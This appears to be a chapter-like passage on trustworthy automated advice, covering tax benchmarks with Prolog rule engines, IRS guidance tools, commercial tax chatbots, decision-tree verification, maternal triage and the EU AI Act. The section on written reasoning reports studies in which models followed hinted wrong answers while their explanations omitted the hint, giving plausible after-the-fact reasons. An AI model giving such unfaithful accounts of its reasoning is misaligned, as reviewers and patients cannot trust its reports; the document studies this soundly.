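The most informative experiment on ordinary income tax is in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme. It uses a test called SARA, made up of nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases. SARA's creators edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, then translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, a programming language for facts and rules. Prolog works backwards from a question to the facts that would prove an answer, much as MYCIN did.

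Suppose Dana earned $40,000 in 2017 and takes the standard deduction. In SARA's notation, the facts look roughly like this:

```
income_(dana_pay).
agent_(dana_pay, dana).
amount_(dana_pay, 40000).
start_(dana_pay, "2017-12-31").
```

The first line records that there was some income, and the others record who received it, how much it was and when. The question becomes `tax(dana, 2017, Amount)`, and Prolog solves for `Amount`. The rules calculate the standard deduction, so the model writes nothing about it.

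*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), which introduced SARA, warns that small mistakes in this kind of translation can cause catastrophic failure. For example, the notation requires both spouses to be "agents" of a marriage. If a model instead lists the husband as the person affected by the marriage, the rules may treat him as single. Prolog also uses the closed-world assumption, so a program with a missing fact can still run and return the wrong tax.

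Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

- **The model calculates.** It reads the nine sections and the case, then works out the tax itself.
- **The model translates the law and the facts.** It writes a Prolog program for both, and the software runs it.
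- **The model translates only the facts.** The software uses SARA's handwritten rules, and the model sees the five most similar cases with their translations.

With either translation method, the system abstains and hands the case to a tax professional if the program does not run, returns something other than an amount, or takes longer than ten seconds. Stricter versions also abstain unless two separate attempts give the same answer.

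### From errors to dollars

A calculated tax that is $3 too low does much less harm than one that is $30,000 too high, so Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each answer would cost. In the table, *y* is the correct tax and *ŷ* is the system's answer.

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The answer is too high | The whole overpayment, *ŷ* − *y* |
| The answer is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the correct tax | A penalty of 20% of the shortfall, 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) |
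| The answer is too low by less than that | Nothing |
| The system abstains | $270 |

The 20% figure is the actual US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax, and $270 is the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.

If a person owes $30,000 and the system answers $22,000, the $8,000 shortfall is over both limits, so the cost is 0.2 × 8,000 = $1,600. For the same person, an answer of $26,000 costs nothing, and an answer of $31,000 costs $1,000. Averaging over all 100 cases gives the expected cost per taxpayer. A company that promised to pay for its system's mistakes would have to charge at least this much to break even.

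In one published result, GPT-4.1 had to reach the same answer both by calculating the tax and by translating the facts. It got 47 cases right and none wrong, and abstained on 53. At $270 per abstention, the expected cost is 53 × $270 ÷ 100 = $143.10 per case.

The table shows how many of the 100 cases each model got right and wrong, with the expected cost per taxpayer. The system abstained on the rest.

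| Model | Calculates the tax | Translates law and facts | Translates only the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong, $299 | 53 right, 13 wrong, $123 | 86 right, 9 wrong, $16 |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong, $6,432 | 75 right, 15 wrong, $47 | 81 right, 13 wrong, $60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong, $533 | 39 right, 31 wrong, $229 | 87 right, 8 wrong, $248 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong, $304 | 38 right, 10 wrong, $250 | 40 right, 16 wrong, $379 |
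| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 right, 78 wrong, $739 | 11 right, 43 wrong, $2,099 | 78 right, 18 wrong, $469 |
| R1-Distill Llama 3.3 | 43 right, 57 wrong, $1,257 | 2 right, 1 wrong, $266 | 29 right, 57 wrong, $6,328 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 right, 91 wrong, $1,066 | 1 right, 43 wrong, $252,028 | 70 right, 27 wrong, $1,917 |
| R1-Distill Qwen2.5 | 38 right, 62 wrong, $505 | 1 right, 2 wrong, $279 | 47 right, 33 wrong, $7,783 |
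| Qwen2.5-Coder | 13 right, 87 wrong, $3,052 | 2 right, 17 wrong, $490 | 42 right, 38 wrong, $4,676 |

A system that abstained on every case would cost $270, and every model that calculated the tax itself cost more, including GPT-5, which was right three times out of four. But the margin of error on GPT-5's cost is almost as large as the cost itself, because a few expensive mistakes account for most of the total.

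For the same reason, the number of wrong answers is a poor guide to cost. When the models translated only the facts, GPT-5 made nine errors and GPT-4.1 made eight. Each model also abstained five times, which cost $1,350 per model. Excluding abstentions, GPT-5's errors cost $228 in total and GPT-4.1's cost more than $23,000. Requiring two matching translations from GPT-4.1 reduced its correct answers from 87 to 81 but cut the expected cost from $248 to $40, so the requirement must have removed the most expensive mistakes. The same requirement raised GPT-5's expected cost from $16 to $29, because GPT-5 had made no expensive mistakes and now abstained more often. The paper's discussion section gives $16 as the result of requiring two matching translations, but its table of results gives that figure for a single attempt.

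Models that reason at length were often worse at translating facts. DeepSeek-R1 got 40 cases right, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, got 78. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning distracts a model from the simple task of imitating the examples. The smaller models couldn't translate the law as well as the facts, but o3 did both well enough to get 75 cases right without any handwritten rules. But nobody would have checked the rules o3 wrote before a taxpayer relied on them.

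The dollar figures are rough. The formula leaves out interest and applies the penalty to every large understatement, whether or not anyone would notice it. It also counts absurd answers in full. Llama's average of $252,028 could only have come from an enormous overstatement, and a real taxpayer would surely question a bill like that. The test also can't detect mistakes in the handwritten rules that the third method uses, because SARA's correct answers come from the same rules.

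### Does the gain survive when the cases change?

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases and answers during training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by asking models to pick out the exact wording of a SARA case from near-identical versions. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o between 25% and 29%.

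They then altered the test by changing numbers in the statutes and adjusting amounts in the cases by up to 30%. They made the same changes in the Prolog versions so the software could calculate the new correct answers. The table shows the percentage of exact answers when the model worked alone and when it translated only the facts. In the altered version, both the statutes and the cases had new numbers.

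| Model | Original, alone | Original, with rule engine | Altered, alone | Altered, with rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 83% | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 88% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 83% | 54% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 85% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 15% | 80% |

The rule engine still helped all 12 models tested, and it helped ten of them more than it had on the original cases. GPT-5's gain rose from 3 points to 15. Someone who saw only the original results could reasonably have concluded that the best models no longer needed the rules.

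The rule engine did not make every model stable. With it, o4-mini's score still fell from 85% to 70% when only the numbers changed. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed only the statutes, o1 scored higher alone (70%) than with the rule engine (66%).

The result reversed for yes-or-no questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. All 12 models did better alone on these, by 6 to 16 points, and rewording the cases made little difference. Kordjamshidi and colleagues think the reasoning is simple enough for a model to do without help. Translating a case into formal logic may also lose details that a model keeps when it reads the original text.

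New numbers are also the easiest kind of change, and neither study tested a new deduction with its own exceptions. The studies also didn't test GPT-6 or the current Claude models. These would probably do better alone, but GPT-6 and Claude still got many complete returns wrong in *TaxCalcBench*.

### Official tools without a language model

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a decision tree for the public, the Interactive Tax Assistant, since 2010. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, trace it to a system the IRS built two years earlier for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from printed publications. The IRS found that the system made staff faster, more accurate and more consistent, and then put a version online. The online version covered 55 topics by January 2021 and receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year.

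A user picks a topic, such as whether medical expenses are deductible, and chooses from fixed answers to each question until a conclusion appears. The IRS can therefore work out in advance what every user will see. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, points out that it could not do this with a tool based on generative AI, and agencies have avoided such tools for guidance because the answers might depart from the law.

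Direct File went further and completed the whole return. It began as a pilot in 12 states, and the IRS made it permanent in 2024, but the Trump administration cancelled it before the 2026 filing season. The IRS published Direct File's source code in 2025, during attempts in Congress to end the programme (GovCIO Media, *IRS Makes Direct File Code Public as Lawmakers Debate Program’s Fate*), so anyone can still read how it worked.

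According to its documentation, the IRS's *Direct File* turned the tax code into plain questions that people should be able to answer without looking anything up. IRS staff worked with the agency's lawyers to develop the questions and logic, and published test cases alongside them. The rules are in a "Fact Graph", which defines each fact by how it depends on others. Taxable income, for instance, depends on total income and deductions. The designers built the graph to handle incomplete returns, so a missing wage figure need not count as zero. This avoids the closed-world mistake that SARA's programs can make.

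The Economic Security Project's *Direct File fact graph and a new way of building civic technology* describes how the developers also started work on a "taxpert interface", which let people who don't write code view the rules and interact with them. This is a practical way to help lawyers, who can approve a tree on paper but can't easily read the program made from it. The published code covers the 2024 tax year, and *Maintaining Direct File's Fact Graph* (2025) describes volunteers' attempt to keep it accurate.

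### Chat models beside a tax engine

Commercial tax software now usually includes a language model, but the model doesn't calculate the return. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, says that a rule engine calculates the tax and Anthropic's Claude writes explanations, such as why a refund is smaller than last year's. In April 2026, TurboTax (2026) announced that people could also use its engine in Claude and ChatGPT. They can estimate their tax, see which documents they need and connect with a human expert, and ChatGPT users can then continue the return in TurboTax.

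TurboTax also advertises that it automates data entry for 90% of tax forms by importing data directly from financial institutions. Where this works, it mostly removes the need for a reading step, which has caused many of the errors in medical and legal systems.

H&R Block's assistant, AI Tax Assist, answers questions while customers fill in their returns with the company's software. H&R Block says the assistant runs on OpenAI's models. The company also offers to have a tax professional review, sign and submit the return. An Intuit executive told Money (2026) that the company tested the leading language models before the 2026 tax season and concluded that they were not reliable enough to prepare taxes. Intuit has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tax software.

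An independent test that season supports its conclusion. The New York Times gave eight fictional tax situations to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. On average, the chatbots got the refund or tax due wrong by more than $2,000, according to The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), which carried the article. Still, 26% of American workers in an Adobe survey said they planned to use AI to help with their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*.

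A calculation engine can't correct everything the chat model gets wrong. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a master's degree is deductible and the customer deducts the tuition fees, the engine will calculate the wrong tax even if its arithmetic is correct. When journalists found mistakes in these assistants in 2024, H&R Block replied that its own experts had got more accurate answers by phrasing questions differently and asking them during the guided interview, according to The Trusted Professional. But customers may not know which phrasing works. A fair test of the current products would have ordinary people use the software on the New York Times's eight cases, with and without the assistant.

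### When the official answer is too simple

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, argue that official tools can mislead people even when the software works as its designers intended. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) takes its title from their term for guidance that makes the law look clear and simple without mentioning or reducing its complexity.

In one of their examples, a car salesperson wants to know whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks a few yes-or-no questions, including whether the degree meets a minimum requirement of the job, and concludes that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. A later version of the answer adds that employees can no longer deduct education expenses at all, which, as Cauble notes, overrides the rest of the answer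 for an employee.

The assistant can also lead people to pay too much tax. Blank and Osofsky describe a student whose swimming scholarship requires her to stay eligible for competitions and perhaps to help with fundraising. The assistant asks how much of the scholarship was payment for services. Her parents reasonably answer "All", and the assistant tells them that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the student keeps it even when unable to take part, for example because of an injury, and the assistant never asks whether she would keep hers.

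"Payment for services" is a legal category, though it sounds like ordinary English. Cauble thinks the IRS should reconsider whether its tool should cover topics that depend on such categories. Quebec's JusticeBot, which asks landlords whether a tenant is "frequently" late, at least shows them how judges have decided similar cases. The IRS could likewise show users how judges have decided cases about MBAs. Blank and Osofsky propose, more modestly, that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or differs from the tool's answer.

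Officials at several agencies defended their tools in interviews with Blank and Osofsky. They said people don't read long explanations, and one agency had found in tests that users would ask a question whose answer was already on the screen. This is a good reason to keep answers short. The officials also said the content could not be inaccurate because lawyers had vetted every answer, but a vetted answer can still be wrong for a particular taxpayer.

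Blank and Osofsky also want agencies to publish their decision trees in full. A survey by Cauble shows why this could matter. She asked whether a patient who leaves a smoky city on a doctor's advice, but gets no treatment while away, can deduct the trip as a medical expense. Of 176 people who read an IRS publication, 77% concluded that the patient could not, compared with 53% of 174 people who worked through the assistant's questions. The publication warns that a trip for general health doesn't count even if a doctor recommends it. The assistant shows that warning only to people who have already answered that the trip was for medical care.

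The correct answer in this case is uncertain, so the survey doesn't show which group was better informed. Cauble adds that hiding irrelevant details can help, since people may otherwise think those details apply to them. A published tree would be most useful to advisers and critics, who could find gaps like the missing scholarship question without clicking through every path.

Professional help does not guarantee a correct return either. In a study of returns for 1999 that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, the IRS adjusted the credit on 51% of self-prepared returns and on 45% to 72% of those by paid preparers, depending on the type of preparer. Human help is also becoming scarcer. Cauble reports that by May 2025 the IRS had lost 17% to 19% of its staff in programmes involved in tax filing. For many people, a chatbot may be the realistic alternative to a simplified official answer.

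### Who pays when the tool is wrong?

When a tax system gives a wrong answer, the taxpayer nearly always pays for the mistake. The IRS promises "reliable answers" from the Interactive Tax Assistant on its website, but those answers do not bind the agency. If a salesperson relies on the tool to deduct the cost of an MBA and an auditor disagrees, the salesperson owes the tax with interest, and possibly a penalty.

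Following the tool's advice is a weak defence against the penalty. A taxpayer accused of negligence can argue that the deduction had a "reasonable basis", but Blank and Osofsky explain that this basis must come from an official list of authorities, which does not include the tool. A taxpayer can also plead "reasonable cause" and good faith. Cauble thinks relying on informal guidance should count in the taxpayer's favour here, though it doesn't settle the matter. In one case the Tax Court rejected this defence from an attorney who claimed to have relied on the instructions for a tax form.

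The swimmer faces no penalty, but she may never learn that she overpaid. If she does find out, relying on the tool won't give her extra time to correct her return.

Bad advice in the taxpayer's favour does no financial harm unless the IRS finds the mistake, and the IRS audits some groups more often than others. It audited 1% of 2017 returns that claimed the credit for low-paid workers and 0.3% of the rest. One study that Cauble cites estimated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers. The same wrong answer that saves one taxpayer money can therefore leave another worse off.

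A taxpayer who wants an answer that generally binds the IRS can pay for a letter ruling. The taxpayer must disclose all the relevant facts, not just those a decision tree uses, and a person at the IRS considers them.

Commercial tax software offers some protection. H&R Block guarantees the accuracy of its software up to $10,000, according to Money Crashers' *H&R Block Review*. Such guarantees normally cover penalties and interest caused by a software error, but not the extra tax or a customer's wrong entry. They would be unlikely to help someone who deducted the cost of an MBA because a chat assistant recommended it. Someone who relies on a general chatbot has even less protection. Jurayj and colleagues mention that the IRS could treat using AI to prepare a return as negligent in itself, although they assume otherwise in their cost estimates.

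Blank and Osofsky would let people use an official tool's answer as a defence against penalties but still require them to pay the tax. This seems fair, because the person would owe what the law required all along. Blank and Osofsky would let a statement bind the agency only if it were the same for every user, since a personalised answer depends on what the user entered. Cauble doubts that this distinction fits the Interactive Tax Assistant, whose designers can foresee every combination of answers. But she thinks it would be odd to let some people pay less than the law requires because a tool misled them.

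Any such defence requires proof of the tool's questions and the taxpayer's answers. Blank and Osofsky therefore recommend that agencies let users download a record of the exchange. An execution trace would serve this purpose well. It would also help the IRS recognise someone who kept changing an answer until the tool gave the result they wanted.

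## What can be verified, and what cannot?

An execution trace can prove what a taxpayer entered and which branch the software took, but the advice may still be wrong. A company that calls its constrained system "verified" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. The table applies these four meanings to the deposit tree.

| Claim | How it could fail for a tenant | Strongest evidence available |
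|---|---|---|
| The tree matches its source | The act allows deductions for unpaid rent, but the tree has no question about rent | Expert judgement, after software has checked the structure |
| The software follows the tree | The program counts 31 days as 30 | Proof |
| The model read this person's answers correctly | "I heard nothing" becomes "the landlord sent nothing" | An error rate estimated from a sample |
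| The advice is good for this person | The tenant recovers £140 and loses a good reference | Expert judgement, and trials that measure how people fare on average |

A programmer can prove that software follows a decision tree because both are exact and the tree has a limited number of branches to compare with the code. But the proof does not show whether the tree is correct, so software could be proved to follow the faulty urine rule in Shen and colleagues' collection.

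Nobody can prove in advance that a model will read every message correctly, because people can describe the same facts in endless ways. In a single case, the system can check its reading by asking, "You said the landlord never sent a list. Is that right?" This catches some mistakes, but a tenant who misunderstood the question may confirm the wrong answer.

### Faults that software can find in a tree

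Comparing a tree with its source requires an expert, but software can first remove faults that need no legal or medical knowledge.

A question is unreachable if no case can get to it. Software can find unreachable questions by following every arrow from question 1 and listing the questions it never visited. Dead branches are harder to find when an arrow leads to them, because the software has to compare the conditions along each path. For example, suppose someone added "Did you return the keys in the last week?" after question 3 of the deposit tree. No tenant could take the "yes" branch, because anyone who returned the keys that recently would already have been told to wait after answering question 2.

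Software can easily check a decision tree for missing branches, which are answers that lead nowhere. For example, each question about a deposit needs an arrow for yes, no and unknown, and software can check for all three. But it can't detect that a question about rent is missing, since nothing in the tree mentions rent.

Contradictions can't arise within a single tree, because each case follows one path, but they can arise in a set of rules. One rule might return the whole deposit if the landlord's list was late, while another lets the landlord deduct for damage. A tenant who burned the carpet and received the list on day 40 meets both conditions. Software can search for such conflicts, and the rules' author then has to decide which rule takes priority.

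The author also needs a test case for every path. The deposit tree has six paths where every answer is yes or no, and five more that end in a hand-over because an answer is unknown, so it needs eleven cases, plus those for the time limits.

Language models are a poor substitute for these checks. Handschuh and colleagues planted structural faults in sets of rules, and ordinary software found all of them, however many rules there were. At 64 rules, language models reviewing the same logic, written as code or as a prompt, found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten attempts. They found contradictions almost every time but never found a missing rule.

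*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper on rules for AI-written code, found that models were less reliable at finding contradictions between rules. Given 11 rules and an opposed version of each, one model identified nine of the conflicts and another only five. Both missed a subtler conflict, between a new rule about preserving data types and an old one about invalid input, in all five attempts. Re-running a recorded case exposed it, because an input that used to return 29.75 now caused an error. Anyone who maintains a decision tree can run the same check by replaying old execution traces after each change.

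A model may be more useful for checking whether a change does what its author intended, which structural checks can't determine. In a pilot by Handschuh and colleagues, a small open model compared changed decisions with the written reason for the change. It found the one decision that contradicted the reason in 29 of 30 reviews, and raised a false alarm in one of 30 reviews of sound changes. The changes were short and the contradictions obvious, so a long statute would be a much harder test.

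### How many cases are enough?

An expert can read every path through a small tree. Each endpoint has exactly one path leading to it, so a tree with 30 endpoints has 30 paths, even if some endpoints give the same advice. At ten minutes per path, reading them all takes five hours.

A decision graph whose branches rejoin, like those in MedDEx, can have far more paths than endpoints. For example, if a graph asks the same ten yes-or-no questions in order regardless of the answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths to a single endpoint.

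The number of possible situations grows even faster. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or about 3.5 billion if each fact can also be unknown. A lawyer would need 364 days to check the million yes-or-no combinations, working eight hours a day and spending ten seconds on each. A tree makes the job manageable because each path depends only on the facts it uses. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a path that uses only five covers 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations.

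A computer can run all million combinations through a rule engine, but someone has to specify what to check. One example is that no tenant loses money if the landlord sent the list late.

The reading step has to be tested on a sample, and a model can get a perfect score on a small sample even if its error rate is high. If a model misreads a share *p* of answers, its chance of reading *n* independent answers correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*.

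| Independent trials without an error | The true error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 770 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Handschuh and colleagues ran 770 constrained interviews without an error, which is still compatible with an error rate of about one in 250. They also cite a payment system that paid none of 300 invoices it should have refused. Dividing 3 by the number of invoices gives an upper limit of 1% on the error rate. The published limit is 1.3% because it was calculated with a slightly more cautious method.

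To show that a model misreads fewer than 0.1% of answers, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even at that rate, about 1% of ten-question interviews could contain a misread answer. If the model makes one mistake in the 3,000 trials, its error rate could be as high as about 0.16%.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the same ten messages 300 times mostly measures consistency. Someone must decide the correct reading of every message, which takes 100 hours for 3,000 messages at two minutes each.

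### Tracing errors in maternal triage

Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families in India over WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. Nurses write the replies, and software flags possible emergencies. At first, a language model did the flagging using a list of danger signs. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only way to analyse the model's mistakes was to read its written reasoning one message at a time, which was impractical at that scale.

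The team replaced it with TRACE, an extract-and-execute system. A model first translates the message into English. A second model call identifies symptoms from a list of 184 that clinicians drew up, along with details such as the stage of pregnancy. A rule engine with 231 rules then decides whether the case is an emergency. The team can trace each mistake to a step and pass it to the people who can fix it.

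| Message | Mistake | Cause | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure is 167 | Missed emergency | The rule covered only patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies | Clinicians |
| Nine months are complete and the operation date has passed | Missed emergency | The list had no symptom for an overdue pregnancy | Clinicians |
| What should be done about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs? | False alarm | The model recorded breathing difficulty, as though the mother had it | Engineers |
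| Bleeding continues a month after a caesarean | False alarm | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding | Clinicians |

On 427 test messages, the original system found 56.5% of emergencies and TRACE found 81.0%. A model with TRACE's rules in its prompt found 83.7%, too close to TRACE's score to show which is better. The rules therefore account for most of the gain, and running them in software mainly makes errors easier to trace. TRACE costs about 1.5 times as much per message as putting the rules in the prompt. Although its errors are easier to trace, TRACE still missed about 28 of the 147 emergencies.

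TRACE has handled 152,421 messages since June 2026, and clinicians have added 48 rules without re-running the full evaluation. This lets them fix gaps quickly. But a new rule can still cause false alarms in cases the system used to get right, so Jagga and colleagues go too far in suggesting that adding rules this way avoids regressions. Replaying old cases through the rule engine would find many of these false alarms with very little effort.

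The tests can't establish whether the advice is good for each patient. Two clinicians independently labelled every message and disagreed on 17%, and the senior clinician's view then counted as correct. In daily use, nurses have not reported more missed emergencies than before, but Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make labelling mistakes under time pressure. A planned randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service should give better evidence of whether it helps families.

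### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

Each answer recorded in an execution trace determined what the software did next. Anyone can change the answer to question 3 of the deposit tree from yes to no, replay the case and get a different conclusion. A model that gives free-form advice can also produce a step-by-step explanation that may look much like a trace, but this explanation is more text from the same model, and the steps it describes may have had little to do with the advice.

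Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical exam questions. When the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell substantially, yet two models almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Masking individual reasoning steps also suggested that many had not caused the answer, although the masking itself may have affected the results.

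Lay readers rated the three models' explanations about equally, while physicians' ratings differed more between models. Patients are therefore ill-equipped to notice when a convincing explanation is wrong.

Asking the model again doesn't solve this. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that consistent answers, and agreement between answers, can hide different reasoning or reasoning made up afterwards. A model could correctly tell ten elderly patients with sudden confusion to go to hospital just because such patients usually need to. It would then fail the patient whose case depends on an unusual heart trace.

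Written reasoning is still useful because people can check its claims. If a model's explanation includes a 60-day limit for the landlord's list, an adviser can look up the limit and find that it is 30 days. But a correct explanation isn't good evidence that the model will handle the next case properly.

Even in a constrained system, the model may give an unfaithful reason for how it read an answer. But a reviewer can ignore that reason and compare the tenant's words with the recorded answer. Handschuh and colleagues found the fault in their telephone triage test from such records.

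### SemTree and the limits of a readable tree

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) describes a system in which the path through a tree is the only reasoning behind a decision. Each question has written criteria for yes, no and unknown. A model called the judge answers one question at a time, and the software records each answer, its probability and the branch taken.

As in ACT, an algorithm fits the tree to the model's answers on labelled cases. It picks the question with the largest information gain, a measure similar to the reduction in Gini impurity:

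IG(q; S) = H(S) − Σₐ (|Sₐ| / |S|) × H(Sₐ)

Here S is the set of cases that reach this point, and Sₐ is the group for which the judge gave answer *a* to question *q*. H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the correct decisions are. Suppose the correct decision is yes for 50 of 100 cases and no for the other 50, so the entropy is 1. The judge answers "yes" for 40 of the yes cases, "no" for 40 of the no cases, and "unknown" for the remaining 20, which are evenly mixed. Only those 20 are still mixed, so the gain is 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

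Each item in ShARC, the main test, contains a written rule, a person's question and some facts about that person. The system must decide whether the answer is yes, no or irrelevant, or reply "more" if it needs more information. In one example, where the decision was "more", the rule is that people new to tax credits must order a claim form, and the person has said only where they live. The judge answered "unknown" when asked whether the facts confirm a required condition, "yes" when asked whether the question concerns the rule's topic, and "unknown" when asked whether the facts rule the condition out.

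The table gives results on all 8,276 test cases. The same judge, a commercial model called JEV, made the decisions in every row.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| JEV decides directly | 68.23% |
| Tree fitted to JEV's answers, from 12 candidate questions | 64.39% |
| Tree fitted to JEV's answers, after adding eight questions aimed at its errors | 67.70% |
| Tree fitted to another model's answers | 47.87% |

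The best tree was almost as accurate as the direct decision and needed only 2.99 questions per case on average. But it was wrong in nearly a third of cases, and each of those wrong decisions had a complete trace. Adding the eight questions corrected 975 wrong decisions but made 701 right ones wrong, so a higher average score can hide many new mistakes.

The fall to 47.87% happened because the two models answered the same questions very differently. When both were asked one question about the same 5,243 cases, the original model answered "yes" 199 times and never "unknown", while JEV answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. The branches suited the original model's answers, so JEV's answers sent many cases down the wrong path.

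A tree written from a statute should be less fragile, because its branches follow the law rather than one model's behavior. A new model could still misread more answers, or return "unknown" so often that most people are referred to an adviser. Replacing the model therefore requires retesting the reading step, even if the tree is unchanged.

SemTree's main advantage is that people can correct its answers one at a time. A Chinese advertising policy bans claims that a product makes people taller, but exempts claims about children's development. The system missed an illegal advertisement for a seaweed supplement because the judge had answered, with a probability of 0.51, that the advertisement concerned children, though it didn't mention any. A reviewer changed that answer, copied the relevant words from the advertisement as evidence, and replayed the case to get the right result.

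Asking about the claim and the exemption in two questions rather than one cut false alarms from 24 to 5 in 65 advertisements, but it missed three of the 18 violations that the single question had caught.

Corrections can also improve the whole system. In a test that sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, 542 of the 553 wrong decisions had at least one wrong answer on their path, so reviewers could look for the errors there. Gao and colleagues adjusted how the judge's scores became answers, reworded 14 questions and retrained the judge on 83 corrected answers. Accuracy rose from 82.04% to 86.16%.

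Readers can also find unnecessary questions in the tree. In the tax credit example, all three answers to the last question lead to "more". The tree has another question like this, and together they came up in 1,786 of the test cases. A reviewer could delete both without changing any decision.

Like other learned trees, the ShARC tree is hard to justify as a whole. It uses the same general questions for every rule, so an expert has no single statute or guideline to compare it with.

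### What records the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system and allow monitoring once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not explicitly require an advice system to record every question, answer and branch.

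The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A charity's deposit adviser would probably not count as high-risk.

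An execution trace should make these duties easier to meet, but it may not record what people did with the advice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, if a nurse overrides an emergency flag, TRACE's record of symptoms and rules will not show why.

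## What happens when a case does not fit the tree?

Software can follow a decision tree exactly and keep a complete execution trace even when the tree has no correct path for the case. The deposit tree fails each of the six tenants in the table for a different reason. The last tenant comes under the new 21-day limit, which applies to keys returned on or after 1 January.

| Gap | Tenant's situation | Result from the deposit tree |
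|---|---|---|
| No tree for the problem | The landlord has changed the locks while her furniture is still inside | Advice about her deposit, or nothing |
| Missing branch | The landlord sent back £600 of her £900 within a week, but no list | "Reclaim the whole deposit", though only £300 is outstanding |
| Unknown fact | A flatmate returned the keys, moved abroad and doesn't answer messages | A hand-over at question 2 |
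| Term that needs judgement | Picture hooks have left 40 small holes in the walls after six years | A question about "fair wear and tear" that she can't answer with confidence |
| Interacting problems | She withheld a month's rent because the landlord wouldn't repair the boiler | A conclusion that takes no account of the rent or the boiler |
| Changed rule | She returned the keys on 5 January, and the landlord sent a list 25 days later | A conclusion that treats the late list as on time |

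Only an unknown fact reliably causes the system to hand over the case. Tenants whose cases involve a missing branch, interacting problems or a changed rule get an ordinary conclusion, and nothing alerts them or an adviser to the mistake.

An author can close several of these gaps by adding a tree for lock-outs, a question about money already returned, and the new time limit. Interactions between topics are harder to cover because the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten housing topics form 45 pairs, and a lawyer would have to consider how the law treats each one. Adding branches will not fully solve the problem of the tenant with the picture hooks.

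### Why some gaps stay open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difficulty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty about borderline cases *open texture*, and thinks all rules in ordinary language have it.

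Defining "vehicle" does not remove the problem, because the definition will contain general words that also need interpretation. For example, if the deposit tree had a further rule that holes are fair wear and tear when a normal repaint would cover them, somebody would have to decide what a normal repaint includes.

Hart thought more precise language wouldn't remove the problem, because people who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, whoever banned vehicles to keep the park peaceful never had to choose between that peace and a child's enjoyment of a toy car.

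An author can force an answer by replacing the vague term with an exact one, such as counting more than ten holes as damage. This makes the advice predictable, but Hart warns that it settles future cases "in the dark". A tenant who left eleven pinholes after 20 years would have to pay. The number also misstates the act's standard, which is only "fair", much as official tax guidance can misstate an unsettled rule by making it look simple. Legislators often choose words like "reasonable" so that courts can weigh circumstances nobody could list in advance.

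They can also give an agency the power to define such a word for particular situations. If a housing tribunal with that power published a table of acceptable wear, the tree could use it.

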